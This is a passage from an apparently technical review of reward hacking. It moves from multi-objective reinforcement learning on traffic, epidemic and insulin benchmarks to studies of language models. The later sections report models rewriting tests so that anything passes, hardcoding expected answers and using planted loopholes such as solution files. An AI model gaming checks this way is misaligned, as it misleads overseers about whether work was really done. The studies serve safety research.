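Changing the weights can't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. For example, the merging task could have two separate rewards, one for average speed and one for gentle acceleration. Blocking the ramp can raise the average speed, and it may well score higher on gentleness too, since cars stopped on the ramp don't accelerate and cars on the highway needn't brake for them. If so, blocking the ramp dominates merging, and a designer who looked through the whole Pareto front wouldn't find the orderly merge.

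Adding travel time as a third objective puts merging back on the Pareto front, because merging shortens trips on average. Keeping the objectives separate makes this addition easier, since the designer doesn't have to choose a weight for travel time first, but someone still has to realise that travel time is missing.

In the epidemic task, the designer could turn the proxy's three terms into separate rewards for few infections, loose restrictions and gradual changes. Political cost would then have no effect on training, however the rewards were weighted. Some policies on the front would have a low political cost by accident. A government that never restricts anything can't provoke unrest over needless restrictions, but it lets the virus spread. The policy with the highest true reward may not be on the front. The early lockdowns in Pan and colleagues' experiments did well on the proxy's two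 main terms, so they could dominate a policy that waits until the public sees the need.

Errors of scope work the same way. If the sensors cover only the road near the merge, every policy on the front is optimized without regard to traffic elsewhere. If they cover the whole road, a separate reward for each stretch would at least expose a standstill on the ramp that an overall average can hide.

### The ends of a front

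A computed front includes policies that few designers would choose to train. At each end, one objective has all the weight, and nothing restrains the agent from exploiting flaws in how the designer measured it. The risk of hacking is therefore probably highest at the ends, although no experiment seems to have tested this inference. The geometric account of Goodhart's law also suggests this. If the true reward is an equal mix of two unrelated objectives of the same size, a proxy with equal weights points in exactly the right direction, while either objective alone is 45 degrees off.

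Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, provide a good illustration. They built a pandemic simulator, using data from 176 countries, in which the agent sets levels from 0 to 10 for closures, vaccination and quarantine. It receives separate penalties for infections, deaths and economic damage, and the last of these is

$$\text{economic damage} = a_{\text{closure}} + 5\,a_{\text{quarantine}}\times\frac{I}{S},$$

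where the $a$ terms are the levels of intervention, $I$ is the number of infected people and $S$ the number still susceptible. With balanced priorities, the agent kept all its interventions below level 3. When the economy came first, it dropped every intervention, and infections and deaths rose to several times as many.

The formula gives that policy a perfect score because it counts no economic damage without closures or quarantine, however many people fall ill. A real economy would presumably suffer if much of its workforce were sick or dead. This omission does little harm when infections also count heavily, because the agent then has another reason to prevent them. Chen and Zilka say they did not calibrate the economic term against real costs and use it mainly to compare strategies.

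### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to have applied multi-objective reinforcement learning to the traffic, epidemic or insulin benchmarks, let alone measured whether it reduces hacking in them. Researchers have studied similar problems with other simulators or methods.

Epidemics have attracted the most work. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) computes COVID-19 policies for weights from about 0.01 to 40, so officials can choose among different trade-offs between health and economic costs. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) argues that linear weights can't recover the full Pareto front. It also criticises earlier work, apparently by the developers of the epidemic benchmark's simulator, for combining the objectives with hand-tuned weights.

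*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) trains robot vehicles with rewards for efficiency, safety and fairness. Its fairness term penalizes unequal queues, and it reduced the worst "starvation" of waiting traffic by up to 86 percent compared with other methods. A similar term might also discourage blocking a ramp, since that leaves the cars on the ramp waiting.

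The insulin papers are less relevant because neither involves an agent that learns a sequence of doses by trial and error. *Optimal Regulation of Blood Glucose Level in Type I Diabetes* (2018) maps the trade-off between glucose control and insulin use with optimal control, which calculates doses from a known model of the patient. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) compares 11 single doses on a diabetes simulator by how close they bring blood sugar to a target after 90 and 180 minutes.

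*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, the method that most closely matches the benchmarks, and tests it on lockdown, insulin and highway tasks. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first discuss what people might care about and write a short list of measurable features. EARS then generates pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. A person or a language model picks the better outcome in each pair, and EARS fits weights to these choices.

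EARS addresses both which objectives to include and how to weight them, but it combines them into one weighted sum and doesn't compute a Pareto front. Its rewards matched the true reward's ranking of test runs more closely than rewards written directly by a language model did. Giving that language model an extremely detailed description of the goal often didn't help.

### Limits instead of weights

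Designers can also separate objectives by maximising one and setting limits on the others. Safety-Gymnasium, a library of simulated safety tasks, supports this by returning a cost alongside the reward at each step. In its velocity tasks, for example, a robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. With $C$ as the cost and $d$ as the most that the designer will accept, the problem is

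$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,C)\le d.$$

The standard Lagrangian method subtracts $\lambda C$ from the reward, where $\lambda$ is a weight that the method adjusts during training rather than one the designer chooses. It raises $\lambda$ while the agent is over the limit and lowers it while the agent is under.

The half-cheetah's sprint reaches 10 metres per second with an effort of 5, and its trot reaches 8 with an effort of 2. If the limit on average effort is 3.5, the best plan is to sprint in half the episodes and trot in the rest, for an average speed of 9. The right $\lambda$ is two thirds, which gives the two gaits equal scores. An agent with that fixed penalty would have no reason to prefer this mixture to sprinting every time, so the weighted sum can't single out the mixture as the limit does. Half the episodes still exceed the limit, because it applies only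 to the average.

Limits have advantages over weighted sums. A doctor may know how much time with low blood sugar is acceptable without knowing how heavily to weight it against other goals. A weighted sum also allows a large enough gain in reward to make up for any amount of harm, while a limit prevents this if the agent respects it.

The usual objection is that the designer still has to choose the right constraints. An insulin agent that minimises cost subject to a limit on low blood sugar can still give too little insulin. To prevent this, the designer has to think of adding a limit on high blood sugar. In the merging task, a limit on acceleration wouldn't stop the cars from blocking the ramp. A limit on average travel time would, but it requires the measurement that the flawed reward lacks.

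### When one reward drowns out another

Separate rewards can also cause problems when a training algorithm combines them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, examined this in GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs and sums each output's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average total from each total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces an output.

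If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\cdots+\sigma_K^2}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the agent learns almost entirely from the second reward.

MO-GRPO, the proposed remedy, rescales each reward separately before adding them. The difference is easy to see in an invented group of four translations, with scores for accuracy and readability:

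| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and readable | 1 | 5 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Accurate, hard to read | 1 | −5 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Inaccurate but readable | −1 | 5 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Neither | −1 | −5 | −1.18 | −2 |

GRPO reinforces the readable mistranslation and discourages the accurate one that is hard to read. MO-GRPO treats them alike.

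Ichihara and colleagues first tested this on a bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options. There were 50 options and three rewards, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. Over five runs, GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. All three rewards depended on the same underlying quality of each option, so the best option for one was the best for all. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about trade-offs, since GRPO's difficulty came from noise rather than from conflicting objectives.

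The translation experiments are more convincing. Training a small Llama model with GRPO to produce easily readable Japanese raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, in some cases because the model wrote English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. Its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a language-model judge preferred its output to the original model's only 36 percent of the time. With MO-GRPO, the judge preferred it 69 percent of the time. MO-GRPO reduces the pressure to exploit the readability measure but doesn't fix the measure, which still gives a high score to text with no Japanese in it.

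Designers also don't always want objectives to have equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change how MO-GRPO ranks outputs, and they present this as an advantage because nobody has to tune the scales. But deliberate choices of scale also have no effect. If a designer multiplied the half-cheetah's effort penalty by 0.1 to make it matter less, MO-GRPO would undo the change.

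### Valid rewards that add up badly

Training on a sum of reasonable rewards can damage the main goal. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, correct format and suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. These answers then filled the groups that GRPO compares, leaving few correct ones to reinforce. Keeping the rewards separate did help to detect the problem, because the total alone would have looked like success.

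The proposed remedy, AMRP, keeps changing the weights to favour rewards that lag behind the others, fluctuate or stop improving. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 55.9 percent accuracy before training, 37.5 percent after training with fixed weights and 60.7 percent with AMRP. But AMRP did much worse than fixed weights on format and length, and its average over all three criteria was lower, at 66.8 compared with 75.4. Fixed weights count as a failure here only because accuracy matters more than format and length, and the weights treated all three equally. Fixed weights also don't always reduce accuracy, since they raised it from 8.5 to 15.9 percent in a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B.

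Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain the failure with a simple model. One reward is for the primary goal, such as a correct answer, and the other is for something easier, such as brevity. The model can favour either. Going for brevity always earns the brevity reward and earns the primary one with probability $\eta$. Going for correctness earns the brevity reward with probability $\eta$ and the primary one with probability $\eta+(1-\eta)\rho$. With equal weights, the expected total for brevity is higher by

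$$(1+\eta)-\bigl(2\eta+(1-\eta)\rho\bigr)=(1-\eta)(1-\rho),$$

which is positive unless one of the probabilities is 1. For $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, brevity earns 1.10 and correctness 1.01, so even a model that gets 91 percent of its answers right has an incentive to stop trying. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO ends up favouring brevity wherever it starts.

This is ordinary misweighting, and a smaller weight on brevity would normally fix it, but GRPO can cancel that fix on hard prompts. Suppose that all eight answers in a group are wrong and one of them is short. If brevity is worth 0.1, the short answer's reward is 0.1 and the others get 0. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, the short answer has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if brevity were worth 1.

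The experiments fit this account. The table shows the share of held-out math problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts when the second reward was for answers under 200 tokens (word fragments).

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Average length, Qwen3-4B (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 13.8% | 22.0% | 9 |
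| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 9 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 14.0% | 22.2% | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 21.7% | 9 |
| TAG | 45.3% | 58.1% | 175 |

All the methods except Li and colleagues' TAG lost most of the benefit of training on correctness, and Qwen3-4B typically gave a bare guess. Li and colleagues also adapted the method from *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which attributes hacking to using one reward ceiling for all prompts when some prompts allow higher rewards than others. The adapted method did no better, at 15.1 and 20.3 percent.

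TAG, short for Trust-Anchored Gating, gives credit for the second reward only if the first is satisfied. With correctness first and brevity second, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. To decide which reward comes first, the method briefly trains a copy of the model on each reward alone and picks the reward that changes the model least, on the theory that shortcuts produce unusual behaviour. The method picked correctness every time, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a trustworthy reward. A designer who already knows that correctness matters most could skip this step.

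Brevity was arguably a badly specified reward, since people want short solutions and a nine-token guess isn't a solution. TAG's formula corrects that and is still a single number, which gives some support to Silver and colleagues' side of the dispute. It can also distinguish models that have the same vector of average returns. Suppose one model gives long correct answers half the time and short wrong ones otherwise, while another gives short correct answers half the time and long wrong ones otherwise. Both average 0.5 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, so they occupy the same point on any Pareto front, but TAG scores the first at 0.25 and the second at 0.5.

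## How far results from simulated control carry over

A method that stops simulated cars from blocking a ramp could fail on a real road for two reasons. Real traffic may not behave like the simulated kind, or the reward that the experimenter declared to be true may not match what people want. Let $J_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{real}}$ be a policy's returns in the simulator and in the world, $R$ the declared true reward, and $R^*$ a reward that captures what people want, supposing there is one. Then

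$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi,R^*)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi,R) = \bigl[J_{\text{real}}(\pi,R)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi,R)\bigr]+\bigl[J_{\text{real}}(\pi,R^*)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi,R)\bigr].$$

Results from simulated control can fail to carry over because of errors in the simulator or errors in the reward. Researchers can reduce the simulator's error by checking it against measurements of traffic, infections or blood sugar, but this doesn't correct the reward. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues scored policies on cost, while Laidlaw and colleagues scored them on health. Even if the simulator predicted blood sugar and cost perfectly, the two groups could still disagree about which one matters.

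### What the FDA accepted

The insulin simulator has the strongest credentials of these benchmarks. Its model comes from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The acceptance covered tests of closed-loop control, in which a device reads a glucose sensor and sets the insulin dose itself. Developers could then test such a device on 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* lists testing new types of insulin and glucose sensors among the other accepted uses.

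All of these uses come before trials on people. Developers still have to apply for permission to test a device on patients and later to sell it, and FDA's *The Content of Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) and Premarket Approval (PMA) Applications* (2012) gives recommendations for those applications. *Diabetes Technology* warns that a controller that does well in the simulator may not do well in patients. The simulator is useful for trying out extreme situations, checking that a controller is stable and discarding poor designs, and it runs a simulated day in under two seconds.

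The accepted model also has gaps. The 2008 and 2013 versions left out daily changes in insulin sensitivity, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* credits the 2017 version with fixing this. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the model also leaves out physical activity, so a good score is not evidence that a policy can handle exercise. Both omissions would matter to a real patient over the benchmark's twenty-day episodes.

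Researchers don't always run the simulator that the FDA accepted. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* used an open-source Python version because the proprietary one only accepts algorithms built inside a particular Matlab tool. A rewritten simulator may well behave like the original, but researchers need to test whether it does.

The FDA also accepted only a model of how glucose responds to insulin, not either version of the benchmark's reward.

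### What data from Austin can establish

Data from Austin, Texas, make the epidemic simulator's city resemble the real one in features such as its hospitals and infection rate. But the data don't establish how people would react to policies Austin never tried, and an agent can explore such policies during training.

Suppose a strict lockdown cut infections by 30 percent a week for four weeks and then ended. A simulator that extends this rate to twelve weeks predicts that infections will fall to 1.4 percent of their starting level. If people tire of the rules after a month and the weekly reduction drops to 10 percent, infections will fall only to 10 percent of their starting level, over seven times as many as predicted. Both assumptions fit the four weeks of data perfectly, so the simulator's error, like that of a flawed proxy, does no harm until a policy leads to conditions the data don't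 cover.

The weight on political cost is a value judgement, so data can't settle it either. Surveys might measure how angry a lockdown made people, but not how many extra infections would be acceptable to avoid that anger.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Traffic control is a more direct test, because researchers have used controllers trained in simulation on a real motorway. In November 2022, the CIRCLES project ran about 100 partially automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go waves, the jams that form for no visible reason when drivers brake and accelerate too hard. The researchers hoped to make motorway traffic at least 10 percent more energy efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025).

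Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the controller that ran on the project's Nissan Rogues. They trained it in a single-lane simulator. The leading car replays speeds recorded from a real driver on the motorway, the agent's car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the agent. The simulated drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model, as in the merging benchmark, with settings that make small disturbances grow into waves.

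The real goal was fuel economy, meaning the miles that all the cars drove divided by the fuel they burned. Since that number is available only at the end of a run, the researchers trained on a proxy that they could compute at every step. They needed five versions:

| Version | Main change to the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalizes the agent's own fuel use and acceleration | Crashes and very large gaps |
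| 2 | Adds 1 point per step and a penalty for gaps outside a set range | Still crashes; fuel economy mostly worse |
| 3 | Counts the fuel of the 24 cars behind as well | No crashes; fuel economy up 20%; largest gap allowed |
| 4 | Adds a small penalty that grows with the gap | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy up 23% |
| 5 | Replaces that penalty with one for missing a target speed | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy up 23% |

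In the first version, every reward was negative, a familiar mistake that let a car avoid further penalties by crashing, much as a hopper can save energy by falling over. The second version added an alive bonus of one point per step, but evidently this wasn't enough to stop the crashes. Its scope was also wrong, since some agents reduced their own fuel use without reducing that of the traffic as a whole. We can't tell which change finally stopped the crashes, because the third version also had a longer planning horizon and gave the agent more information.

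Jang and colleagues also note that the easiest way to save energy is to stop, which is close to what the cars on the blocked ramp do. To prevent this, they made the car accelerate whenever the gap in front became too large, and penalized the agent for relying on that override.

A realistic fuel model of one car has jumps where the gears shift, and an optimiser can exploit them by driving unsteadily in a way that suits only that car. The project therefore trained on a smoother model that averages over many vehicles, which was less accurate but made a better reward function.

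### Choosing what to deploy

The final controller adjusts two settings of the car's own cruise control, the maximum speed and the gap to the car in front, instead of pressing the pedals. A central server suggests target speeds from live traffic data. The controller combines two neural networks, one for speeds below 60 miles per hour and one for speeds above. The simulated results show why one network wasn't enough. In these tests, 4 percent of the cars were automated. Each cell gives fuel economy in miles per gallon, then average speed in miles per hour.

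| Simulated traffic | Human drivers only | Low-speed network alone | Deployed combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 / 11.6 | 36.0 / 12.7 | 34.6 / 12.7 |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 / 40.1 | 46.5 / 39.5 | 46.0 / 39.3 |
| Free flow | 36.9 / 71.9 | 49.2 / 52.1 | 36.8 / 72.1 |

In free-flowing traffic, the low-speed network cut fuel use by 25 percent, but it did so by slowing vehicles by 28 percent. Because the researchers also looked at speed and the number of cars getting through, they treated this as a fault and gave up the whole fuel saving. Their original goal had turned out to be incomplete, and they made the trade-off themselves after scoring the candidates on several objectives.

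### What happened on the road

The road tests had problems that the simulator didn't. On Monday, five cars tried the new controller, and the researchers found delays in the cruise control and a server that sent only default values. The cars used changes in their satellite position to tell whether they were heading west. This failed when they stood still, which is common in the congested traffic the controller was meant to improve. Bad weather stopped the main fleet on Tuesday. The server went offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday, so Friday was the only day the full fleet ran without a reported fault. The researchers had also limited how far the speed setting could differ from the car's recent speed, because drivers had complained, so the policy used on the road differed slightly from the one they had trained.

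Jang and colleagues measured the automated cars' effect on traffic with 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of motorway, which recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Nobody knows how the same traffic would have moved without the automated cars, and traffic varies too much for a simple comparison between days, so they compared vehicles close behind an automated car with vehicles further back. The closer vehicles varied less in speed and had lower estimated fuel consumption. In slower traffic, a measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 10.2 within 300 metres of an automated car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres.

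The fuel result is weaker than it looks because vehicles close behind an automated car also drove more slowly, and the researchers measured fuel use per unit of time, not distance. As an invented example, a car that burns 1.5 grams of fuel a second at 25 metres per second uses 60 grams per kilometre. If it slows to 20 metres per second and burns 1.3 grams a second, it uses 65 grams per kilometre. The fuel figures also come from models applied to the camera tracks, which is why *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* describes an experiment to check the models against real vehicles. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They report a gain of about 9 percent for a congested scenario in simulation but give no corresponding figure for the road.

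The smoothing itself seems more believable, though training in simulation may not account for all of it. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a project design that allowed several kinds of controller, including explicit rules. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report that a single car with a hand-designed feedback controller smoothed traffic during the same experiment.

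The most useful evidence about reward hacking comes from before the road test, when the simulator exposed the crashes, the huge gaps and the slow driving while they were still harmless, and the researchers fixed them. The road test can't show whether a hack learned in simulation would work in real traffic, because the researchers had already removed every hack they knew of. A one-lane simulator also couldn't expose a hack that involves changing lanes. The researchers did have a model of other drivers cutting in, and switching it on weakened the smoothing in tests of an earlier controller, described in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024).

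### A checkable reward for language models

Language models differ more from the benchmarks than real cars do, but some results have carried over. ORPO's chi-squared penalty also prevented hacking in a language model, and adding up several reasonable rewards can mislead a language model much as it misleads a robot. But researchers need a true reward that they can compute exactly and keep out of training if they are to study hacking in language models as closely as in control tasks.

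*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task from the Countdown numbers game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files and can edit both. One contains the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the test that checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. A pass with a wrong answer counts as a hack, so researchers can identify hacks without judging the model's intentions.

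When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the proxy, only two learned to hack, while the others got better at the game. The researchers then added supervised fine-tuning, a common preparatory step in which a model first learns to imitate worked examples. They used 15,599 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted. After this step and the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever did, so the examples alone don't determine the outcome.

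The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also seems to have learned a particular method of hacking from the examples. It almost always rewrote the test so that anything would pass. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had discovered hacking without examples instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

The tendency carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, hacks made up 3 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's passing solutions before any of this training and 38 percent afterwards. Here the model hacked by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into its code. (Another language model identified these hacks, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, so the HumanEval figures are less exact than those from the numbers game.)

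Removing the hacks from the examples before fine-tuning worked best as a remedy. Hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests also suppressed hacking, but the stricter wording reduced the true reward to zero. Khalifa and colleagues also tried giving hacks a reward of $1-p$ instead of 1. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $q$, honesty has the higher expected reward only when

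$$q > 1-p.$$

With $p = 0.25$, cheating is worthwhile until the model solves more than three quarters of the problems. With $p = 0.75$, that threshold falls to a quarter, which fits the finding that larger penalties worked better.

### Planted loopholes

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tests finished models instead of training them. The models play text games such as Wordle alongside a simulated file system they can explore. The researchers plant loopholes in this environment, and software flags any use of them. The table gives the average share of trials in which the 12 models used each loophole. Each trial is three games in a row.

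| Planted loophole | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| A file with the solution | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% |
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
| A file that changes what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% |

A model's score on one loophole is a poor guide to its score on another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28 percent of trials. In separate experiments with fewer models, harder games led to more hacking, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Models that could remember earlier games nearly always hacked again after doing so once.

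Like the benchmarks, this testbed has loopholes that are easy to check, but no model trains on its flawed reward, so it can't show how hacking develops. The software also counts opening the solution file as a hack, even if the model was only looking around, and it can't detect a loophole that nobody planted.

### What a traffic controller can't do

In the merging task, a policy can only set accelerations. It can't change the code that computes its reward, so it can only exploit the reward by finding ways of driving that the formula overvalues. A model in Countdown-Code, however, can read its task description, find the test and rewrite it. In Markov decision process terms, its actions include changing its own reward function. The closest control tasks are those where the agent can fool a sensor, as with the sprinkler in the tomato garden, but there the designer has placed the opportunity on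 the map and the agent finds it by chance while exploring.

Unlike a traffic-control network, a language model also starts with knowledge from elsewhere. It may have learned the idea of cheating from text or from another model's examples, and may then apply it to a different task by a different method. Control agents can't show this kind of transfer. A network that has learned to block a ramp can't apply the idea to insulin dosing, because its inputs would have no meaning there. Control agents also can't show whether an instruction not to cheat works, or whether a model would hide its cheating from someone reading its reasoning.

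Simulated control benchmarks remain useful for other questions. Training takes little enough compute to repeat with many seeds. Lichtlé and colleagues trained a motorway controller, a network with four layers of 64 units, in about six hours on 90 processors. The actions are also continuous, so an agent can exploit a reward in small increments. A hack in Countdown-Code takes a single turn, whereas an insulin agent can do harm through slightly low doses over thousands of steps. Comparing files catches every hack in Countdown-Code but would not detect the insulin agent's behaviour.
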